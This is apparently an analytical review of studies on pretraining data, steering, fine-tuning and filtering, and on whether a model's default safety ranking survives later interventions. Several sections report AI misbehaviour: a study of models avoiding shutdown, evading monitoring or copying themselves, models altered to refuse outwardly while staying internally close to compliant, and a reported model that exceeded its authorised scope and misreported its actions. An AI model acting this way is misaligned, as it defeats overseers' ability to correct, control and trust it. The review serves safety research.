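| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
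| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

By default, the clean model is less toxic than the model trained on toxic data, by 8 points on Toxigen and 15 points on Real Toxicity Prompts. After each of the six interventions, the model trained on toxic data is less toxic than the clean model on both benchmarks.

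Its advantage varies with the method and the benchmark. On Toxigen it is about 20 points with weak or medium steering, 11 with DPO, 3 with the prompt and less than 2 with supervised fine-tuning. On Real Toxicity Prompts, DPO gives the largest advantage, almost 17 points, while steering gives only 5 or 6.

Supervised fine-tuning did little more than close the gap between the two models' default Toxigen scores. It lowered the toxic-data model's score by 12 points and the clean model's by 2, which left them nearly equal. The remaining difference could easily be noise, since there were only two seeds and these figures have no error bars. The fine-tuning and DPO data were also general instruction and preference datasets, and data chosen to reduce toxicity might have given a different result.

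DPO also shows how the ranking changes across more than two models.

| Share of 4chan text | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxigen after DPO | 38.86 | 33.91 | 27.45 | 26.88 | 29.34 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts after DPO | 29.67 | 19.85 | 13.02 | 13.19 | 15.97 |
| Loss after DPO | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.73 | 2.74 | 2.75 |

Before any intervention, toxicity on Toxigen rose with the share of 4chan text over this range. After DPO, the order is reversed for eight of the ten pairs of models (Kendall's tau of −0.6). Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a tau that low or lower about 12% of the time, so this count alone is modest evidence. The smooth fall and rise in both toxicity columns makes chance a less likely explanation.

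Under strong steering, the toxic-data model was also somewhat harder to attack with automatically optimised jailbreak prompts than the clean model was.

### Comparing the models at equal loss

Comparing the models at the same steering strength makes the toxic-data model look better than it should, because steering damaged it more. In the clean model, the three strengths raised the loss by 0.03, 0.12 and 0.28, almost exactly in proportion to the square of the strength, as Wolf and colleagues' theory would suggest. In the toxic-data model, the increases were 0.03, 0.23 and 0.61. The last increase means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 46%, so the Toxigen score of 2.63 comes from a badly damaged model.

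The extra damage is hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. If the toxicity direction overlapped less with everything else, a push of the same size along it should have done less harm. The same nominal strength may have moved the toxic-data model's activations further, which would also help explain why its toxicity fell so much.

Medium steering of the toxic-data model and strong steering of the clean model result in nearly equal losses (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the toxic-data model does clearly better on Toxigen, where it scores 8.19 against the clean model's 19.82 (lower is better). Their scores on Real Toxicity Prompts are nearly the same, at 14.28 for the toxic-data model and 13.33 for the clean one.

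The next table extends this comparison to other losses. It uses steering alone and allows random mixing of neighbouring settings.

| Loss allowed | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.63 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 24.8 | 37.4 |
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
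| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

The clean model does better when the limit on loss is very tight, because the toxic-data model starts with a slightly higher loss and can be steered only a little before reaching the limit. The exact crossing point is uncertain because the published losses have only two decimal places. At limits of 2.65 and above, the toxic-data model scores 12 to 18 points better on Toxigen. On Real Toxicity Prompts, its advantage shrinks from about 4 points to zero at a loss of about 2.87, where the curves cross again.

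At that point, the clean model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts was still falling more than twice as fast per unit of loss as the toxic-data model's. Nobody steered the clean model harder, so its results at higher losses are unknown, but its score might well have fallen below the toxic-data model's.

But this near-tie holds only when steering is the sole intervention allowed. After DPO, the toxic-data model scores 13.02 on Real Toxicity Prompts at a loss of 2.73, while the clean model reaches 13.33 only at a loss of 2.88. If prompting, steering and both kinds of training are all allowed, and mixing is possible, the toxic-data model leads on both prompt sets at every loss from 2.62 to 2.88.

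A test of responsiveness should measure how much each model's loss rises from its own default. Two comparisons on this measure need no interpolation, because weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models and DPO raised it by 0.11 in both. Each time, the toxic-data model was less toxic on both prompt sets, by 5 to 20 points. The comparison is even simpler for the model trained with 5% 4chan text, which after DPO beat the clean model on both toxicity scores and had a slightly lower absolute loss. The reversal therefore holds at equal increases in loss, although its size depends heavily on the intervention and the prompts.

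### The claim to beat every baseline

Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that weak steering of the toxic-data model "outperforms all baselines in detoxification while maintaining the lowest cross-entropy loss". Their own results contradict both the detoxification claim and the cross-entropy claim.

The baselines include the six interventions on the clean model, plus two methods, MEDA and INST. Both label pretraining text by toxicity, then prompt the model for non-toxic text at test time. MEDA scored 22.02 on Toxigen and 28.32 on Real Toxicity Prompts, with a loss of 2.71. INST scored 18.99 and 30.09, with a loss of 2.73.

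The weakly steered toxic-data model has a lower Toxigen score (16.25) than all eight. On Real Toxicity Prompts, however, it scores 20.09, well above the clean model's 13.33 with strong steering. Its loss of 2.65 is also higher than the clean model's loss with prompting (2.62) or weak steering (2.63).

The figures still show a good result for the weakly steered model. It dominates five of the eight baselines (medium steering, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, MEDA and INST), and none of the eight dominates it.

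### How far the result generalises

The models were small and briefly trained. The OLMo models that Merullo and colleagues studied were trained on up to about 2 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many. If a concept must appear a certain number of times to be represented well, a dataset that large may contain enough toxic text even after filtering, and adding more might help less. The best share of toxic text would then also be different, and Li and colleagues say that developers should find it by experiment.

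The experiments covered only toxicity, which is a matter of style and content that a scorer can detect in a single passage. The results are weak evidence about deception or cheating on tests, where a model has to pursue a goal over several steps.

The toxic text also differed from the clean text in style and subject matter. Posts on 4chan are informal and argumentative, and many concern the kinds of demographic groups that appear in Toxigen. Some of the benefit could come from familiarity with these features, which might explain why steering gave a much larger advantage on Toxigen than on Real Toxicity Prompts. The difference might also arise because the researchers trained their probes on Toxigen. If those probes also supplied the steering directions, the directions would probably suit Toxigen best.

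The 10% model was also trained on about 2 billion more tokens than the clean one. The researchers compared models at equal token counts on MMLU, where accuracy ranged only from 31.2% to 32.8%, but they don't report the toxicity tests that way. A useful control would add the same amount of harmless forum posts to C4. If the resulting model were as easy to steer as the 10% model, the toxicity of the text would not be the cause.

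The researchers chose the 10% share because it gave the lowest steered toxicity on Toxigen, then reported Toxigen results for that share, so this selection probably inflates the advantage somewhat. The reversal doesn't depend on this choice, because steered models with more than 10% toxic text were still less toxic than the steered clean model, and DPO gave lower toxicity at every share tested. For steering, the results on Real Toxicity Prompts are a fairer guide to the size of the advantage because they played no part in choosing the share.

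The researchers may also have missed some of the harm steering did to capability, because after steering they measured capability only by loss on web text, which can hide severe damage to a narrow skill. They ran capability benchmarks only on the models before intervention. Average accuracy on eight of them was 52% for the clean model and 51% for the 10% model, and MMLU scores were not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

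Perspective may rate a damaged model's garbled text as harmless, so a low toxicity score at a loss of 3.23 does not necessarily indicate good behaviour. The paper reports no human ratings that could settle this. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) also warns that Perspective's scores can change without notice, and recommends rescoring old outputs before comparing them with new ones. That will soon be impossible because the service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

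Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with larger models or a different scorer. The closest thing to a rebuttal is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out dangerous biological knowledge, which suggests that exposure to bad data helps with tendencies such as toxicity but not with precise knowledge. Li and colleagues call their result "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data, which is far too strong a claim for one family of small models. The evidence gives much better support to their more modest recommendation to judge pretraining data by how the model behaves after post-training.

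## Other pretraining experiments, and when a default advantage lasts

The 4chan experiment covered one kind of bad behaviour in small models. *Alignment Pretraining* tested a wider range in models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained each base model on about 550 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much text as in the 4chan experiment, and varied only the documents about AI systems. All the models then got the same post-training, so the results show whether a safer base model stays safer after it.

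### Documents about AI systems

The researchers trained one version of the model on ordinary web text. For a filtered version, they removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the total, and replaced them with other text. For two more versions, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents described AI systems that deceived people or resisted shutdown in one version, and AI systems that faced the same choices and behaved well in the other.

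The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. One question was whether to design a successor model around its developers' goals or secretly around the model's own. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents to match 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

Some other models were trained on the synthetic documents only late in base training, either in midtraining (a final stage of 50 billion tokens with better-quality text) or in an extra billion tokens after that. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices after post-training, without a system prompt.

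| Documents about AI | Articles, base | Articles, post-trained | Textbook, base | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 29.2 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 40.1 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67.2 | 44.6 | 59.8 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 | 67.9 | 39.0 |
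| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 | 21.6 |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 12.6 |

Adding aligned documents throughout gave a lasting advantage, although post-training reduced it. On the article questions, that model's lead over the unfiltered model fell from 36 points to 22, while the filtered model's lead fell from 14 points to 4.

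Before post-training, the model with misaligned documents throughout was 6 points worse than the unfiltered model. Afterwards it was 8 points better, because post-training lowered its rate by 24 points and the unfiltered model's by 10. It also overtook the filtered model, and the textbook questions are the better evidence for this because none of the added documents addressed them. On those questions it went from 18 points worse than the filtered model to nearly 6 points better.

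After post-training, these models ranked in the same order under all four system prompts tested. The researchers trained each version only once, though, so their error bars cover changes in question wording but not chance differences between training runs. The model that reversed the order also had a sharp drop in its misalignment rate early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

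Misaligned documents did lasting harm when models were trained on them only late. Those models finished about 10 points worse than the unfiltered one. Recency alone can't explain this, because the model trained on misaligned documents throughout had the same amount of them in midtraining and about ten times as many before that, yet it ended up behaving better than the models that got them only late.

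Three other models combined filtering with aligned documents. Across all eleven models, Kendall's tau between the base and post-trained rankings on the article questions is 0.67, so the default test was a fairly good guide to the post-trained ranking. But among the six models with aligned documents, tau is only 0.07. Their base rates were all below 10%, and the differences between those rates barely predicted which model would do best after post-training.

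### One recipe gives one point

Adding aligned documents lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks after post-training, from 49% for the unfiltered model to 47% for the two models with late aligned documents and 45% for the one with aligned documents throughout. The largest losses were on everyday physical reasoning questions, where adding aligned documents throughout lowered accuracy from 66% to 55%. Adding misaligned documents throughout lowered it to 54%, so the loss probably has little to do with whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well.

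The model trained on filtered text, with aligned documents at the end, had the best trade-off between misalignment and capability. Its misalignment rate was 11.9% and its average capability score was 48%. The paper treats this model mainly as a side experiment. Each model was trained only once, so a difference of a point or two in capability could easily be chance.

Every model got the same post-training at the same strength, so these results give one point per model rather than a frontier. The safety examples in post-training also mostly covered harmful requests and toxic text, while the test covered deception and the pursuit of power. The researchers suggest that this mismatch is why post-training slightly *raised* the misalignment rate of the model trained on aligned documents throughout.

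The researchers copied most of their training recipe from OLMo 3 7B, so it is a useful comparison. It was trained without any of the added documents and chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of article questions, close to the 13.2% for the model trained with aligned documents throughout. OLMo 3 had different pretraining data and an additional stage of reinforcement learning, so the cause of its low rate is unclear. Still, the result suggests that the unfiltered model's 34.9% may be well above the lowest rate that model could reach.

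The questions test whether a model recognises the misaligned action as well as whether it chooses it. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. A capable model can evidently tell which action is misaligned, so a low misalignment score is only weak evidence about what it would do in a long task with real consequences.

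### Teaching a model to mark bad text

Developers can also leave bad text in the training data and label it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with several others in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, an early study of trade-offs between alignment and capability in pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In the labelling approach, called conditional training, they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on a classifier's score, then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker.

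They plotted each training method by its rate of unwanted content and by how far its output probabilities were from GPT-3's, as a rough measure of capability. For all three problems they studied (toxic text, leaked personal details and badly formatted code), no other method did better than conditional training on both measures. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also reduced unwanted content, but it lost the most capability of any method on two of the three problems. The capability measure favours models trained the same way as GPT-3, so it may overstate how much capability the alternative methods lose.

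This frontier compares finished pretraining runs and doesn't show how far further training could improve each one. The closest experiment to that switched a model from normal to conditional training partway through. The score for leaked personal details was 0.0023 when the switch came for the last tenth of training, 0.0018 when it came for the last half, and 0.0013 with conditional training from the start. Starting earlier helped, but it also meant more training on labelled text.

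In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) extended the idea by rewriting harmful text as well as marking it. For example, they prompted a model to write a conversation in which a parent explains a sensitive topic to a middle-school child. The parent had to keep the original ideas, rephrase anything harmful and explain why it was sensitive, and every sentence had to be safe even out of context. They also turned the most harmful passages into examples of refused requests, and inserted a marker at random points in harmful text.

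The marker allows another intervention, a decoding method called SafeBeam. As the model writes, SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly drops the half most likely to produce the marker next. Ordinary decoding in these experiments picks each token at random from the ten most likely.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten and marked text at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

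| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | beginning |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | beginning |
| After further training on maths | about 20% | beginning |
| Automatically optimised jailbreaks | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The best model therefore depends on the decoding method. A developer who tested with ordinary decoding would reject an early start, although it gives the best results on ordinary harmful requests with SafeBeam. Under an optimised attack, the early start no longer has an advantage with SafeBeam.

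Pretraining on safe text alone produced the least safe base model under ordinary decoding, which fits the 4chan result. The models hardly differed in capability, with average benchmark scores between 35.6% and 37.2%. With SafeBeam, an earlier start led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests.

An earlier start also meant more safety text in total. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, so timing seems to matter under ordinary decoding. That argument is weaker for SafeBeam, where the model that had seen the marker most often did best on three of the four tests.

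In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a short safety verdict after about every hundred words of pretraining text. They compared their 1.7-billion-parameter model with a standard one and with one released by Maini and colleagues. All three almost never complied with direct harmful requests, so a test of default behaviour couldn't distinguish them. When an attacker wrote the start of the response or optimised the prompt, the model trained with verdicts was the most resistant. But its post-training also contained verdicts, so this resistance can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

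### Removing knowledge and suppressing a disposition

Filtering seems to work well for dangerous knowledge, though filtering out bad text looks like a mistake if that text can make a model easier to correct. A model needs little specific information to have a disposition, or tendency to behave in some way, such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. But knowing how to carry out a laboratory procedure depends on precise facts, which may appear in only a small share of the training documents.

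*Deep Ignorance* filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of documents. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text.

Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' dangerous knowledge did not increase. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology.

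The filtered models still did well on the biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

A model can also infer filtered information from the remaining texts. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this with small models trained on an invented world of drugs and their effects. They removed every text that named a harmful effect before the drug that causes it, but kept texts that named the drug first. After post-training, the models refused direct requests to cause harm. But an attack that supplied the start of the response worked 31% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning, 43% of harmful requests succeeded. Removing all mentions of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell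 from 73% to 54%.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether a model with no knowledge of a subject is hard to train to refuse questions about it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens from the training data of some models and whole documents from the training data of others. They then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones.

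| Pretraining data | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced by a blank | about twice the unfiltered rate | no notable increase |
| Medical tokens visible but not learned from | slightly below the unfiltered rate | no notable increase |
| Medical documents removed | only slightly above its rate for ordinary questions | high |

Replacing the tokens therefore made the model less knowledgeable and easier to control. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is different because it is mostly made up of ordinary words, which the model has seen in other contexts.

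If they are right, this kind of control is crude. The filtered models could distinguish medicine from everything else, but were worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble allowing one and refusing the other.

The distinction between knowledge and dispositions is still a hypothesis. It explains these results fairly well, but nobody has filtered both kinds of text from otherwise identical models and compared the effects. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* also fits it awkwardly, because removing documents about AI reduced a bad disposition in the base model, although most of the filtered model's lead disappeared in post-training.

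### When the advantage lasted

Differences in default behaviour lasted longest where later training did not address them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), using models that assign ships to trade routes in an invented world. They midtrained some models on documents about a charter of seven rules for these decisions, and a control group on unrelated text. They then fine-tuned both groups on examples that demonstrated five of the rules.

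Both groups learned those five rules equally well, but the charter documents still gave an advantage on the other two. GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, followed those two rules 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. The aligned documents in *Alignment Pretraining* may have had such a lasting effect for the same reason, since post-training there barely addressed deception or power-seeking.

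A small amount of conflicting data can wipe out the advantage. Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

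The size of the advantage also depends on the training method. On a version of Gemma 4, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over the control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Both methods used tasks where the choice that followed the charter was also the profitable one.

*Alignment Pretraining* found a similar difference between the effects of neutral and harmful training. After post-training, training on a further 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left each model's misalignment rate roughly unchanged. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four main versions broadly misaligned, and none was consistently less affected than the others.

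In three cases where a worse model overtook a better one, the worse model had probably learned something during pretraining that the intervention could use. The model trained on 4chan text was better at recognising toxicity, and the model that saw Maini and colleagues' marker from the beginning could use SafeBeam best. The model that saw misaligned documents throughout pretraining may have learned more clearly what post-training was meant to suppress. This last explanation is the least certain, because models that saw similar documents only late in pretraining should have learned this too, yet they stayed worse than the unfiltered model.

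All three models saw the relevant text from the start of pretraining. A reversal might require this early exposure, or the pattern might be a coincidence in three small sets of experiments. Adding the misaligned documents only in the first half of pretraining would help separate the effect of early exposure from the effect of the total amount of misaligned text.

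## Who applies the intervention, how durable it is, and what this means for release decisions

In each of those three reversals, the model that was worse by default overtook the other only after someone applied the right intervention. Many users run a model as they received it, and most of them couldn't steer or retrain it.

Suppose that a share $q$ of a model's use happens with the intervention switched on. If the default rate of unwanted behaviour is $d$ and the rate after intervention is $f$, the rate across all use is

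$$U = qf + (1-q)d.$$

With a capability loss of 4 points, intervention reduces the invented model A's rate from 10% to 6% and model B's from 20% to 2%. B has the lower overall rate only if $q$, the share of use that includes the intervention, is above 5/7, or about 71%. If half of all use includes the intervention, A's overall rate is 8% and B's is 11%.

A developer can often make $q$ equal to 1. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and serves customers through an API, it can apply the intervention to every request. Customers then get by default what the tester called the post-intervention behaviour. If the weights are downloadable, each user decides whether to apply the intervention, and $q$ could be very low.

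Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI pays for this, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so there is no guarantee that anyone will apply an intervention, even if it barely reduces a model's capability.

### Steering in both directions

A model that is easy to steer towards good conduct may be just as easy to steer away from it. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) separates authorised steerability (how reliably builders and users can get the behaviour they intend) from unauthorised steerability (how easily attackers can get behaviour the builders have disallowed). A frontier score measures only authorised steerability.

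Hoscilowicz tested six versions of Qwen3 on 76 scenarios that invite a model to avoid shutdown, evade monitoring or copy itself. Each model answered once with a short instruction to be transparent and accept being overridden, and once with one to prioritise finishing the task. The table shows the percentage of valid responses in which a judge model found the unwanted behaviour.

| Qwen3 version | Told to accept oversight | Told to put the task first |
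|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 23.5 | 65.9 |
| 4B Instruct | 4.2 | 71.8 |
| 4B Thinking | 9.9 | 81.7 |
| 30B Base | 25.4 | 60.0 |
| 30B Instruct | 2.8 | 81.7 |
| 30B Thinking | 4.2 | 73.2 |

30B Instruct was the safest model under the good instruction and tied for worst under the bad one. In 11 of the 15 pairs of models, the model that did better under the good instruction did worse under the bad one. Most of these 11 pairs compare a base model with a post-trained one. Among the six pairs of post-trained models, two show the same reversal, two keep the same order under both instructions, and two are tied. Post-training seems to have made the models better at following both good and bad instructions.

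Smaller differences in the table mean little. Each percentage for the post-trained models is consistent with a total of 71 responses, so the two Instruct models differ by a single response under the good instruction. The 30B Instruct model refused 20% of the tasks under that instruction, compared with 13% under the other, so part of the improvement came from refusals. Hoscilowicz didn't report results without either instruction or measure any loss of capability.

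The paper summarises steerability as the gap between the two columns. That gap grows when the good instruction works better, but also when the bad one does, so it shouldn't serve as a safety score. Two separate numbers are more useful. One is the reachable frontier, $F_m(c)$. The other is the highest rate that an adversary could reach with some set of interventions $J$:

$$W_m(c) = \max\{\,U_m(j) : j \in J,\ C_m(j) \le c\,\}.$$

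The limit on capability cost belongs here too, because a badly damaged model is of little use to an adversary.

$F_m$ and $W_m$ can differ greatly if the builder has more access than the adversary. A company that keeps its weights private can retrain the model, while outsiders can only send it requests. Once the weights are public, outsiders can do nearly everything the builder can, so the objection is much stronger for open models than for closed ones.

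### Safe outputs and the state behind them

An intervention can suppress a symptom while leaving its cause in place. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built an extreme example by training altered versions of three small open models. The altered versions refused harmful requests as reliably as the originals but were much closer internally to a model that complies with them. Neither tests of the models' answers nor a classifier that read their activations consistently separated the altered versions from the originals.

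The researchers then disturbed both versions in the same ways.

| Test | Original models | Altered models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance after a small targeted change to the internal state | 3–48% | 54–86% |
| Steps of harmful training before compliance reached 80% | 10–25 | 5 or fewer |

Random changes of the same size produced harmful compliance on at most 12% of prompts, so the altered models weren't simply fragile.

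These models would pass both a default test and a frontier test, because their default rate is as low as the originals' and pushing them further towards safety would reveal nothing. Only pushing them away from safety shows the difference, so Jiang and colleagues argue that safety audits should include intervening on a model as well as observing it.

The paper doesn't claim that ordinary training produces such models. The result proves that the problem is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. Some of the original models also gave way fairly often, so the test measures how vulnerable a model is rather than sorting models into safe and unsafe.

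An intervention can also have a large effect without having found the cause. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies a common way of locating concepts inside a model, in which researchers copy part of the model's internal state from one input to another and measure how much the answer changes. Many researchers take a larger change as stronger evidence that the copied part carries the concept.

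If the state is split into two perpendicular parts, their effects roughly add up:

$$e_{\text{whole}} \approx e_{\text{part}} + e_{\text{rest}}.$$

On film reviews, copying one learned part of Qwen2.5-0.5B's final state changed the answer 3.0 times as much as copying the whole state. The rest of the state must therefore push the answer back by about twice the effect of copying the whole state. Training had rewarded larger changes, which favoured a part that the rest of the state counteracts. When the researchers instead trained the part to match the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

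A steering vector tuned to minimise a measured rate might similarly work by overpowering the model's usual answer without changing whatever produces the behaviour. This is an inference, because Tanyel and Ayvaz studied concepts such as sentiment, not harmful conduct. The mechanism may not matter to someone who only wants fewer harmful answers today. It matters more if the prompts change, somebody trains the model further or an adversary looks for a way round the intervention. A tester can check those cases directly, without first working out what the intervention does inside the model.

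### Testing how long an intervention lasts

An instruction works only while the person who controls the prompt keeps it there, and activation steering works only while the operator keeps applying it. Training changes the weights, so its effects survive copying, but later training can undo them.

Jiang and colleagues' second test suggests a simple measure of durability. Let $U_m(i,t)$ be the rate of unwanted behaviour after intervention $i$ and then $t$ steps of further training. The durability at a threshold $\tau$ is

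$$t_\tau = \min\{\,t : U_m(i,t) \ge \tau\,\}.$$

They set $\tau$ at 80% and tested every five steps. A developer who needs a rate below 5% should use a much lower threshold.

The further training should include harmless data as well as harmful data. *Deep Ignorance* found that circuit breaking stopped working after harmless fine-tuning, and a small share of conflicting examples made Baines and colleagues' model largely stop following its charter. Testing straight after the intervention would not have revealed either problem.

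Durability can also become part of the frontier. Instead of counting the rate immediately after an intervention, the tester counts the worst rate during the next $T$ steps:

$$F_m(c,T) = \min_{i:\,C_m(i)\le c}\ \max_{0 \le t \le T} U_m(i,t).$$

A model that looks excellent at $T = 0$ could be mediocre at $T = 100$. The result depends on the training data, so the tester has to fix the data in advance for every model, just like the intervention family.

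Filtering pretraining data is among the more durable interventions, but its durability varies. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested filtering in open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

### Developers who compete for rank

A published ranking also changes how developers prepare their models. At the ICML 2026 conference, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analysed this as a game. Each developer $i$ has a model of latent quality $\theta_i$, which the developers know and the benchmark's designer doesn't. The designer first announces an amount of tuning, $\Delta$, that every model will get before the test. Each developer then chooses an amount of extra training for the benchmark, $e_i$. The model's score is $v(\theta_i, \Delta + e_i)$, and the developer's payoff is

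$$R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i),$$

where $R$ is the reward for a given rank and $c$ is the cost of the extra training. Ordinary benchmarks have $\Delta = 0$. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer could gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that nobody does any extra training, so the models rank by quality. The developer in place $r$ could overtake the one above with some amount of training $e_r$, and it gains by doing so if

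$$c(e_r) < R_{r-1} - R_r.$$

When this holds for any pair of neighbours, zero training is not an equilibrium, and neither is any other outcome. Chen and colleagues prove that any equilibrium must keep the models in order of quality. The developer in last place therefore gets nothing for its extra training and would do better to stop. The next developer up can then stop without losing its place, and so on up the ranking. That leaves zero training as the only possible equilibrium, which is already ruled out.

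Chen and colleagues state in the abstract that current benchmarks have no equilibrium. Their theorem shows this only when overtaking is worth the cost for at least one developer and each developer settles on one definite amount of training. An equilibrium in which developers choose that amount at random could still exist.

Tuning every model before the test can restore an equilibrium. The first steps of training usually bring the largest gains, so after enough of this tuning, overtaking a rival takes more training than the higher rank is worth. In the only equilibrium, nobody then trains further, and the models rank by quality.

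The researchers estimated the effect with five Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. With no common tuning, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, changing it took 384,668 extra steps. A developer willing to train for up to 1,000 extra steps to move up a place would do so in the first case but not in the second.

The larger figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to runs of only 3,000 steps. Neighbouring models in the experiment also differed in size by a factor of two or three, while competing models in practice are often much closer. The qualitative result seems more reliable than the figure.

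Developers may also face many tests at once. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a benchmark's datasets as voters and the models as candidates, then examines how many datasets a developer must train on to put a chosen model first. It would be useful to know that number for any collection of safety tests.

### Where the assumptions may fail for safety

The theorem assumes that one latent quality ranks the models in the same order at every amount of tuning. The 4chan experiment violates this assumption because the model trained on toxic text was worse before preference training and better after it.

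It also assumes diminishing returns to training. Safety interventions can have increasing returns at first, as steering did in the example with a default rate of 99%. If training does too, a little common tuning could move models onto the steep part of the curve and make overtaking easier.

With a great deal of tuning, every model's failure rate may approach zero. That might remove the incentive to do extra training, but it would also remove most of the information in the ranking. The game also doesn't limit capability loss, so a model that refused every request could win. A safety version would have to rank models at a fixed level of capability loss.

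Chen and colleagues consider it a success when developers stop training for a capability benchmark, because that training raises scores without making models much more useful. But safety training is often useful in itself. A model that refuses dangerous requests by default protects people who will never apply an intervention. If a leaderboard ranked models only after the tester had made them all safer, developers would have less reason to do safety training themselves. Publishing the default score next to the frontier score would preserve some of that incentive.

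### How current practice mixes the measures

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and of accurately reporting its actions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

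These were default tests, run on a model OpenAI had already trained for release. They were appropriate for deciding whether to release that version, but they don't show whether a little more training would have fixed the problem, or how much of the new persistence it would have removed. AISI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December, but its existence doesn't answer either question.

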